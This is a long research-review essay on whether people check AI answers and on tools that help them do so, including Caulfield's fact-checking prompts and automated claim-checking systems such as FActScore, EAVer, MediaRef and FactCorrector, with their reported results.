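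Most tests of AI give no credit for declining to answer when sources are poor. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) propose a score that does. They give search agents sets of documents and control what share is untrustworthy, irrelevant or false. A correct answer earns 1 and a confident wrong answer earns 0. Declining to answer earns more the worse the documents are, from 0 when all of them are sound to 1 when none are. Several openly available agents answered confidently even when their sources had obvious warning signs.

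### Counting origins when AI writes the pages

Copied articles used to be fairly easy to spot because they kept the original's sentences and often its mistakes. A language model can rewrite the same press release as a news story, a blog post and a newsletter with no sentence in common. Many people who use models this way don't mean to deceive anyone, but readers still lose the shared wording that would have revealed the copying.

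Zhu and colleagues' documents show how easy deliberate deception has become. One model produced about 60 documents from each false conclusion, in four styles and under the names of 15 invented institutions. The researchers had told it to keep the figures consistent, so a search for an unusual figure like "17.3%" would have linked the documents. Someone who wanted to hide the connection could vary the figures too.

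Comparing the wording of pages is therefore becoming a weaker test of whether they are independent, and different wording should no longer count as a sign that they are. The reader has to find out who observed or measured what the pages report, and whether anyone else did so separately. For the school's exam results, the original source could be the exam board. If a page names no person or record behind the claim, it is safest to treat the page as a possible copy and leave the odds that the claim is true unchanged.

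## Whether people check AI answers, and using AI to help them

Most readers of AI answers rarely trace a claim or open the cited pages, but they trust an answer more because it has links. AI can make checking much quicker, though people who rely on a model's explanation tend to miss errors they would catch by reading the source.

### How often people open the links

The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of their visits to these pages. They also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits compared with 15% when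 there was no summary.

The true rate of clicks on cited sources may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Not every summary needs checking. The typical one was 67 words long, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier report on the same data. Someone who only wants to know when a shop closes may reasonably read the summary and stop.

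Searches that produce a summary are more often phrased as questions, so people might have clicked less on those pages anyway. A randomised experiment can separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the type of search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites one in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes an experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users over two weeks, which is probably the same one.

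Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy doesn't make them open many links either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references most, at rates of about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the rates were low for all nine.

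Professional researchers don't always check references either. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 13 of 75 researchers who use AI admitted citing papers it had suggested without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, which helps explain how so many invented references get into print.

People report more checking when they describe their habits in general. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI in May 2025 for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 95% said they verified its answers some of the time. Only 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. The most common method was to look for more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the AI gave.

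These answers don't contradict the browsing data, because "some of the time" can mean once a month and people can check a claim without clicking on the link provided. But the American college students in Brodsky and colleagues' trial reported using lateral reading far more than they used it in the test. Clicks are therefore a better guide than surveys to how much people check.

### Citations that nobody opens

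A citation seems to raise trust even when nobody looks at it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers shortened each reply to three sentences and attached zero, one or five citations. These came from a web search on the reply rather than from ChatGPT. Some participants instead got deliberately irrelevant citations, taken from searches on other people's questions.

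Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first bracketed number, and the difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues present only weak evidence for the claim in their summary that even random citations raised trust. Trust rose by about 0.39 points with relevant citations and about 0.13 with random ones, and the paper reports no test of whether the smaller gain differs from zero.

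It is also odd that relevance mattered as much as it did, because people could see a cited page's address only by pointing the mouse at the citation number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations, or about 10%. In the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. Much of the gap between the two probably comes from chance differences between the people in each group. The analysis makes such differences look more certain than they are, because it treats ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people.

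People who checked a citation trusted the reply less. They may have checked because they already doubted the reply, or seeing the source's address may have made them doubt it. People who checked a random citation did not rate the chatbot's later replies any lower, so finding one irrelevant source apparently didn't make them warier.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in a web browser. Citations again made the answers seem more credible without making people feel they needed to check them. When people did check, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. Checking those sources can show that Copilot misreported a page, but it doesn't independently confirm what the page says.

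Some people read too much into an AI's citations or stated confidence. A search-assisted answer can cite a page that the model never opened, but one of eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link makes it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research". Another interviewee took "high confidence" to mean that the AI had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to.

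Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people an example of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw icons for its sources, and others saw neither. The labels and icons had a small effect on people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once the researchers told them whether the answer was right. Nobody tells people this in ordinary use, so their first impression is usually the only one they have.

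When people do open the sources, it often helps. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 11 cases in which someone gave a correct answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one. In seven of them the person had checked sources, and in the other four ChatGPT had provided none. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant at first accepted the answer, then opened the sources and noticed the mistake. Other participants checked sources and still answered incorrectly.

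### Training people to judge AI answers

No published trial seems to have tested whether teaching people lateral reading, or any other method of source evaluation, makes them better at judging AI answers. This is a serious gap, because many library guides now recommend lateral reading for checking those answers. Teachers can also get ready-made lessons that apply lateral reading to chatbots' answers, such as Mah's 60-minute Stanford lesson *How do I fact-check AI search results?* and Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*.

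The closest controlled studies taught students about AI rather than about sources. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly chose some final-year high school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then worked on math puzzles using ChatGPT suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not reduce that rate.

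A two-hour workshop had a better result. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compares 76 pupils who took the workshop with 40 who did not, all aged roughly 13 to 15. When they used an AI model for six science exercises, the trained pupils were less likely to rely on it uncritically. But classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable, and the analysis left out 46 of the original 162 pupils, so the two groups may not have been comparable. *Fostering Critical Thinking Toward AI-Generated Content in Middle School Students* (Ignat, 2026) evaluates a longer, five-session course for seventh-graders, also without random assignment.

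The contrast between the text and the workshop fits the trials with ordinary web pages, where practice seemed to matter. But it comes from only two studies, with different tasks and age groups. The tasks also test different skills, since a student can find the error in a mathematical puzzle by working through it but has to consult other sources to check a claim about Danish wages.

### Caulfield's new routine

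In October 2024, Mike Caulfield gave a keynote on SIFT and search at an information literacy conference at Plymouth State University. Everyone else there wanted to know what SIFT for AI looked like. Caulfield had insisted for two years that SIFT for AI was just SIFT, and the question annoyed him. On the flight home he decided to work seriously on AI, but he became absorbed in writing prompts and largely forgot the question until the following summer, when several people asked him about updating old SIFT materials. He concluded that people wanted something that would do for AI what SIFT had done for web search, rather than a replacement for SIFT. They wanted a few simple moves, well-tested techniques and an active way of teaching them.

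His new routine is "get it in, track it down, follow up". The person puts the claim into an AI search tool, follows the answer's links to the original source, and gives the AI further instructions instead of accepting its first answer.

He says in *Deep Background*, a Teaching in Higher Ed podcast interview, that AI makes the first step easier because many people freeze when they have to choose search terms, and an AI lets them paste in the whole claim. That may carry a risk, since Aslett and colleagues found that people who pasted a false story's headline or web address into Google usually got an unreliable site among the results. An AI might avoid this problem by rewriting the claim as several neutral searches, but probably not if it searches for the headline's own words.

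Caulfield's classroom example concerns a news story about a study of chocolate and memory:

1. Students click on a prepared link that produces a first answer in AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool. They don't need to read it closely, because its main job is to get the model onto the topic.
2. They look for the study itself. The answer links to a news site called Study Finds, which links to the journal article. They note that the article is recent, that it appeared in a journal, and that its highlights mention flavanols (compounds found in cocoa) but not chocolate.
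3. Each student fills in the blank in a follow-up prompt. It tells the AI to evaluate the evidence for the student's claim in a table that matches evidence to rebuttals and rates how strong the evidence is.
4. They discuss the tables in pairs, choosing the evidence they find convincing and the points they want to look into further.

Filling in the blank is harder than it sounds because a student can ask whether this study shows that chocolate increases recall, or whether eating chocolate improves memory, and the evidence for the two claims is different. One table listed the bitter taste of flavanols as a possible cause of some of the effect, which made Caulfield wonder whether sweetened chocolate would work at all. The table also included a long-term study of older adults, but they had taken supplements.

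A follow-up question can also lead an AI to correct a wrong answer. In the podcast, Caulfield describes an AI that first accepted a claim that a man had voted for George Washington. When asked for the evidence for and against the claim, it replied that the man could not have done so, because he lived in Connecticut, which held no popular vote in 1789.

Caulfield advises against arguing with the AI because it will either switch to agreeing, leaving the user unsure whether the pressure caused the change, or keep defending its answer. Asking for both sides avoids this because it doesn't reveal which answer the user wants. But a request for rebuttals will also produce some when the claim is true, so a follow-up could lead a student to abandon a correct answer. Caulfield's example can't show how often that happens.

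### The Deep Background prompt

Caulfield has also written a much longer prompt, Deep Background, of about 3,000 words. People can paste it into a chatbot or use a ready-made version in ChatGPT. Caulfield's *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released* contains the full text of an earlier version, which tells the model to sort the statements in a text into verified facts and errors, rate the reliability of each source from 1 to 5, write a corrected summary and give a verdict.

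A librarian would recognize some of its instructions. The model must mark state-controlled media with an asterisk and warn that these sources are unreliable on anything involving the state's interests. It must rate social media posts low as evidence of facts, but may use them to show what people are saying about a subject. This is close to the ACRL Framework's idea that authority depends on the question.

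The most useful command may be "another round", which in the earlier version tells the model to look for three more sources, if it can find them: one that conflicts with the majority view, one that supports it and one that gives a completely different answer. *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, Panke's interview with Caulfield, describes the later version. Caulfield removed a section on what a fact-checker might say because people focused on that verdict and paid less attention to the context.

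Caulfield tests his prompts far more than most people do. He says he ran nearly 1,000 prompts through the earlier version and checked every line of the output for about 150 of them. When he worked methodically through Gemini 2.5's links, he found that it started inventing them around the tenth or eleventh. He told Panke that he would have recommended Gemini if he had clicked on only the first few. A random sample would have given him a better chance of noticing the problem quickly.

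He also reports that the AI was good at finding better coverage but poor at tracing material to its source, especially at finding who took an old photograph and when. He could usually find the original in a photo archive much faster himself.

None of this is controlled evidence. Caulfield wrote the prompt, chose the examples and judged the results. He says the prompt's summaries were more accurate than the alternatives, but he gives no error rates, and the models he tested have since been replaced. His evidence for the chocolate exercise is the enthusiasm of the teachers who took part, which doesn't show what students can do afterwards. His older teaching material eventually had a trial with comparison classes, and the new routine needs one too.

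### When the model's explanation is wrong

A simpler kind of help is for a model to explain whether a claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a search engine in controlled experiments with 80 people. People relied too heavily on the explanations when these were wrong. This happened less when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but people still did no better than with the search engine. Search results and an explanation together also had no clear benefit over search results alone.

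The models in that study are long obsolete, but the problem remains. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false ones that the researchers had planted. Some participants could check the answers against the full article, some saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and some saw only a model's explanation.

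| Help provided | Time per answer | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Let w be the share of wrong answers that people caught. Accepted answers include the wrong ones that people missed, 0.3(1 − w) of the total, while correct judgements include the wrong ones they caught, 0.3w. Right answers that people accepted count equally in both columns, so subtracting one from the other leaves:

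0.3(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.3(1 − 2w)

For people with an explanation, this difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, which makes w about 0.4.

Their overall accuracy does not show how many errors they missed. The three groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, because people who accept almost everything are right about almost all the correct answers. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have scored about 95% and those with paragraphs about 84%. The explanations would have looked like the best help available, even though people using them would still have missed more than half of the errors.

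The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so people mistook the justifications for checks. A model that looked for mistakes might have helped them more. But someone who asks a chatbot why its answer is right is asking for much the same kind of justification.

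When the answer was a single fact, such as a location, people were about equally accurate with all three kinds of help. For lists and summaries, those with the full article did better than those with an explanation.

Using AI is not always worse than searching the web. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports trials with 2,858 people in which conversations with AI increased belief in true information and reduced belief in false information as much as web searches did. The danger is greatest when the model is wrong and the person reads only its explanation.

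Asking an AI for the passage that supports a claim therefore makes more sense than asking it for a verdict. The reader can use the browser's "find" command to check that the cited page contains the passage as quoted, and then read the sentences around it. This keeps much of the time saved by using AI and leaves the judgement to the reader.

### A first map, or somebody else's thinking?

The obvious objection to the chocolate exercise is that the AI does the interesting work of finding the evidence, coming up with rebuttals and rating their strength. Caulfield partly shares this worry, and in the podcast he compares relying on AI to relying on Google Maps, which can leave people unable to say how the streets connect three years after moving to a new town. A student who leaves the searching and weighing to the AI may learn few of the facts and be no better at approaching the next question.

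Caulfield replies that beginners could not have done that part themselves, because it takes years of experience to see the most important questions about a paper's methods. The AI provides a preliminary overview of these questions, which students then explore.

Another of his examples is the deathbed kiss between two soldiers in *Wings*, a silent film from 1927. Many people today see it as a love scene. When Caulfield asked the AI to interpret it as a historian would, it gave several possible explanations: deathbed scenes allowed characters to show emotions that were otherwise discouraged, closeness helped soldiers cope with the war, and silent films exaggerated every expression. The answer also included what the scene may have meant to some audiences, whatever the film-makers intended. Few students would think of all these ideas, but they can look for research on each one and argue about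 which ones fit.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn a subject. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them without it. Those who had used AI scored higher that day, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. If students chose how to use the AI, those who used it as a tutor may have been keener to learn.

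That experiment measured knowledge of a topic, and the evidence on learning to judge claims is less encouraging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at telling true from false. *Althea* (2026) tested an AI fact-checking tool with 642 people and examined whether such help teaches people to check claims or only to accept the tool's verdicts while they have it, which its subtitle describes as a "tradeoff". The title of a study in three countries, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), suggests something similar, where metalearning means learning how to check for oneself.

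Students notice the trade-off too. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues interviewed 20 students who had used Google for one unfamiliar topic and ChatGPT for another (*Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape*, 2025). One complained that Google had sent her through three websites with different explanations of how the internet works, when she wanted a single simple one. Her complaint is reasonable for a beginner, but someone who never compares explanations gets little practice at deciding between them.

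Caulfield's reply is convincing for a classroom but much less so for someone alone with a phone. His students have to trace the study, write their own claim and defend their choice of evidence to somebody else. Without a teacher, most people would probably stop at the table, as they now stop at the summary above their search results. Even in class, students will find it harder to notice what the map leaves out than to test what is on it.

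One remedy is for students to write down their own doubts about the study before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare the table with. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that could show whether the order matters. It randomly assigned students to reason through each task before consulting an AI, to use the AI at any point but check its output against course materials, or to use it freely.

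Caulfield teaches something similar for web pages by asking students to guess what kind of source they are looking at before they investigate it. Without a guess, they can't be surprised by what they find. The chocolate exercise could begin the same way, with each student predicting what the study tested and how strong the evidence will be.

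## Building source evaluation into models and checking tools

Most people who ask an AI a question have no teacher to make them open a source, but developers can build some of the librarian's steps into the model that writes the answer or into a separate program that checks it. Current programs reliably split answers into claims, but they are much worse at rejecting claims that lack support, and many never check who published the evidence.

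### One claim from start to finish

Suppose an AI writes that the footballer Paul Pogba won the World Cup with France in 2018 and retired from international football in 2020 in response to President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The retirement is a false story that really circulated. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, use it as an example because Google returned a BBC page and a page from Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, that disagreed about it. A full checker would take seven steps:

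1. Split the answer into claims that make sense alone: Pogba won the World Cup in 2018, Pogba retired from international football in 2020, and Macron's comments were his reason.
2. Write queries that do not assume the answer. "Pogba quits France over Macron" favours pages that accept the story, so the program also tries "Paul Pogba France team October 2020".
3. Retrieve the pages and record their dates.
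4. Check who publishes each page. Media Bias/Fact Check, the website that assesses news outlets, flags Mehr as untrustworthy.
5. Mark each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, without counting copies of one story separately.
6. Trace the claim to its origin. Only Pogba could say what he had decided, and he publicly denied the story. Match records provide a separate check, because he played for France at the European Championship in 2021.
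7. Keep, revise or withdraw each claim. The World Cup stays, and the retirement and the reason for it go.

Most systems carry out only some of these steps.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore (2023) established this kind of checking. It splits a text into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information, and looks for each in a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The text's score is the fraction of these facts that the source supports. The splitting method suits only biographies, so SAFE (2024) extended the idea to other subjects. SAFE makes vague references specific, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and runs up to five Google searches for each remaining claim.

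*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes later checking tools. VeriScore skips opinions and other unverifiable statements. FIRE (2025) keeps searching until it has enough evidence to decide. VeriFastScore (2025) searches sentence by sentence and uses one trained model to extract and judge the claims together. The paper's own system, also called EAVer, groups claims about the same person or event and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it judges those claims without searching. Otherwise it searches and writes a short memo of the evidence, which it can reuse for related claims.

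They tested these systems on answers that people had labelled claim by claim:

| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 66% |
| FIRE | 38 | 48% |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 42% |

The search counts are averages over this test and another one. EAVer matched the best earlier system with about a fifth of the searches, but both still passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. SAFE, which ran on GPT-4.1, did slightly worse on this test than GPT-4.1 without searching, but better on the other. Claude Opus 4.8 without searching beat most of the systems that searched, so a better model may help as much as a better procedure.

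EAVer's confidence was only a rough guide to when it should search. In the other test, its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims can be deceptively familiar. A search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a model can easily pick the wrong year.

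Checkers also reject true claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had checked. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its accuracy on accepted claims is far lower in the table above, but the two tests used different answers, and claims that two people agree on are presumably easier. The share of supported claims also fell by about 20 percentage points when Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches. "Unsupported" therefore means that the checker found no support, which is a reason to look further rather than proof of an error.

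Splitting an answer into separate claims causes fewer problems. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and the model had missed three other claims in the answers.

### The claim that answers the question

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) studied 170 AI answers to questions about misleading stories from Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the 1,913 claims in those answers directly addressed the question. One answer included the false claim that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, when it is free, and the correct claim that the number to call is 119. A score that counts every claim equally would rate this pair as half right, even though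 the claim that answers the question is wrong.

Niwa and colleagues tested six models as checkers, and all six were less accurate on the most important claims, those that answered the question, than on supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 77% of the supplementary claims correctly but 67% of the claims that answered the question. The gap was statistically significant for three of the six models. A developer who looks only at a checker's average accuracy would miss this gap.

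The surrounding answer can also mislead a checker. When LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, was given a claim and the passage needed to judge it, it labelled 54% of claims as supported. When it was also given the question and the rest of the answer, the figure rose to 93%, although the prompt said to judge only the claim. The other three small models showed the same bias, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected. A checker should therefore be given each claim without the answer it came from, after another component has replaced words like "he" and "there" with the names they refer to.

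Niwa and colleagues also set a date for each judgement, because 46% of the questions had answers that could change. A checker needs such a date to catch an error like the one about PayPal's former chief executive.

### Searching without a suspect in mind

A hint about the answer can ruin a search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents so models could not answer from memory. Ten models searched these documents to answer questions. In some runs, the user's message suggested a wrong answer.

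The suggestion lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. The two GPT models did worse mostly because their queries returned opposing evidence far less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points even though its searches returned that evidence as often as before, so better queries alone would not have helped it.

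The order of search results also mattered. Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page of results, so that either the one supporting the right answer or the one supporting a wrong answer came first. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first clearly increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 8 and 66 points. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave the wrong answer even after opening the document that supported the right one. When the models received all the evidence at once instead of searching for it, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

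The models had only three actions in the test of order, and the documents were about 18 words long, so the effects may be smaller in a real search. Still, the results support having one component search with neutral queries and another judge all the evidence together without knowing what the user suspects. Telling a model to look for opposing evidence is less dependable, because some models then opened more of it but became less accurate.

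*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) has a program write several queries for each claim, varying them with synonyms and questions. It also recommends using the claim's own keywords, which could bring back loaded phrases like "engineered famine" when the story is false.

### Three ways to use a publisher's reputation

A search system normally ranks pages by how well they match the query. Ge and colleagues tested three points at which a program can also consider the publisher:

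- Before ranking, it removes pages from publishers with low credibility.
- During ranking, it adds a credibility score to the relevance score: total = relevance + β × credibility, where β sets how much credibility counts.
- While writing, the model sees a description of the publisher beside each passage, sometimes with an instruction to disregard unreliable ones.

The researchers collected 611 claims on which a model judged that Google's results disagreed. They report that making good use of information about publishers significantly improved the accuracy of the answers.

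Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the relevance and credibility scores instead of adding them. This matters when a reputable page is off topic. Suppose one page has relevance 0.1 and credibility 0.95, and another has relevance 0.6 and credibility 0.4. If β is 1, adding gives 1.05 and 1.00, which ranks the off-topic page first, while multiplying gives 0.095 and 0.24, which ranks the relevant page first. In their test on 120 health documents, multiplying raised the precision of the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. But their documents came with labels identifying the poor sources, which the open web does not provide.

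A stricter option is to search only approved sites. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that a service can trust these sites but cannot answer every question from them. Niwa and colleagues' study shows how this can happen even with a long list. They allowed sites that some institution had vetted, including government bodies, companies, universities and established newspapers. Nearly every claim had at least one page from an approved site, but the annotators could not find enough evidence to decide 29% of the claims.

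### Background checks on publishers

A single score doesn't show the reasons behind it. A background check is a short report, with citations, on who publishes a source and how reliable it has been, so a reader or a model can decide which facts matter for the question. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, made writing these reports a task for language models, partly because a popular search chatbot had denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news.

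A fact belongs in the report if it could change how much somebody trusts the source. Common examples are the owner, the funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 human-written reports from Media Bias/Fact Check, removed their ratings, and set 1,000 aside for testing. The program writes a report in four steps:

1. A language model writes a first version from what it learned in training.
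2. The program runs seven fixed searches about the publisher, covering different parts of a background check.
3. A smaller model looks for an answer to a set question in each result, such as who funds the publisher.
4. The language model adds these answers to the report one at a time.

GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts in the human-written reports without searching and 26.1% with searching, and contradicted about 6% either way. The first two scores somewhat understate how much the generated reports covered, because even a human-written report compared with itself scored only 84.1%. But the generated reports often left out essentials, such as who edited a publication or which fact-checks it had failed.

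The background checks still seemed to help people. Eleven researchers in language technology answered questions on controversial subjects and known misinformation, each with two web pages that disagreed. They rated how hard it was to decide which page to trust, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The average was 1.95 with background checks and 2.88 without. With the checks, they also found the questions slightly easier, but that difference could have been chance. Schlichtkrull did not report whether their answers were more often correct with the checks, and a check that makes a decision feel easier could also make people too confident.

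In the test on models, GPT-4 answered each question from one of the two pages, once with a background check and once without. The researchers preferred the answer written with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one written without it in 26, and rated the rest equal. They also felt less misled by the answers written with a check. The evidence that these answers taught people more is weaker than Schlichtkrull suggests. People thought the answer with the check gave a better understanding 69 times and the answer without it 56 times. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

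### What MediaRef added

Live searches cost money and their results change from day to day, which makes it hard to compare models fairly. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, therefore assembled 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets. They searched for each outlet's name with words such as "funding", "ownership" and "bias", and added the pages that the human-written reports cited. Including these pages should make the task easier than searching the open web. They also removed pages from sites known to cite Media Bias/Fact Check, to keep models from copying its conclusions.

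Eight models wrote reports with and without these documents. With the documents, the share of facts they recovered changed by between -0.6 and +3.1 percentage points, and every model recovered 25% to 30% of the facts and contradicted 5% to 10%. GPT-5 mini made the fewest errors but did not recover more facts than GPT-3.5. The newer models had apparently not solved the task, although the models tested are now old.

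Two of the researchers rated 108 reports without knowing which model had written them. Most reports were clear and relevant, but fewer contained information that would affect a reader's trust or details that a reader could verify. Reports on local outlets were the weakest, with 71% of the 34 scoring no more than 1 out of 3 for informativeness. According to one report, *The Jackson Sun* had no public record of failing a fact-check. That may mean the paper is accurate or that no fact-checker has examined it. A system that treats an empty report as a warning would penalise local papers, which are sometimes the only source on local events.

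Some errors came from the prompt's instruction not to delete anything when adding new evidence. One report on a Boston television station first listed no notable failed fact-checks but later described the station as an example of an outlet that had distorted facts. Mistral's model sometimes replaced its opening points with "Same as previous response". Nichols and colleagues did not test whether the new reports improved readers' judgements or the answers of other models.

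### Tools that leave the verdict to the reader

*ReadProbe* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) is an early tool for lateral reading. The user pastes in a text, and a language model writes five questions a reader might have that the text does not answer. Each question has to make sense on its own as a web search. The tool sends the questions to Bing, takes the top three pages for each, and writes an answer of up to 100 words with citations. For a post about microchips in vaccines, the questions covered the microchips, the supposed link with deaths among young people, and how mRNA vaccines work. The tool did not label the post true or false.

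This means people don't have to choose search terms, but the answers cover only the questions the tool generates. Users in a small pilot liked the tool. Zhang and Pradeep acknowledge that only a larger study with a control group could show whether it improves judgement.

ReadProbe's approach later became a public competition, the 2025 DRAGUN track at the Text REtrieval Conference, which runs shared tests of search systems. According to *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026), entrants wrote questions that a careful reader should ask about a news article, then wrote a report with citations to help the reader judge it. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) explains that the organisers chose these outputs instead of a true-or-false label to support lateral reading.

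Browsers can offer similar help. Chrome has an "About this page" option behind an icon beside the web address. Caulfield says one of his 2018 blog posts inspired it. People reading an AI answer would have to open the cited page to use this option, and few do. A short note about the publisher next to the citation would reach more readers.

### Rewriting the answer to fit the evidence

Once a checker has found an error, another model can correct it. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that splits an answer into claims, retrieves pages for each, and estimates the probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and every page starts with a reliability weight, such as 0.99 for a reliable source and less for others. A language model then estimates how strongly each page supports or contradicts each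 claim.

A claim that ends above 0.5 counts as true, one below 0.5 counts as false, and one that stays at exactly 0.5 counts as unverified. The correcting model uses the related evidence to rewrite the false claims and removes the unverified ones. The process repeats until the answer reaches a set score or stops improving.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how this might handle the Pogba story. Suppose that a page is reliable with probability s, that reliable pages are right 90% of the time, and that unreliable pages are right half the time. A page that supports the claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by:

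(0.9s + 0.5(1 − s)) / (0.1s + 0.5(1 − s))

This is about 8.6 for the BBC, with s = 0.99, and 2.3 for Mehr, with s = 0.5. The BBC contradicts the claim, so the program divides by 8.6 instead of multiplying. Starting from even odds, the two pages together give odds of 2.3/8.6, or a probability of about 21% that Pogba retired. If the search also returns two copies of Mehr's story and the program treats them as independent, the probability rises to about 60%, and the checker accepts the false claim. FactCorrector discards duplicate pages but would probably miss a reworded copy. The program therefore needs to trace stories to their origin as well as weight sources by reliability.

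Tracing is the least developed of the seven steps. *CAAFC* (2026) includes a prompt for getting a model to name the smallest set of primary, authoritative sources that could directly settle a claim. For the Pogba claim, a good reply would name his own statement and the French team's match records. A model may still fail to find the source it names, as Caulfield saw with old photographs. He prompts the model to search photo archives, link to any match, and ask the user to compare the pictures.

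FactCorrector improved answers considerably by its own measure. On one set of questions, the average share of supported claims rose from about 71% to 92% across four models. But the program that guided the corrections also graded them. The human evaluation was less favourable:

| Result of the rewrite | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong claims successfully corrected | 67.4% |
| Wrong claims not corrected enough | 26.4% |
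| Correct claims preserved | 60.9% |
| Correct claims not preserved | 27.7% |

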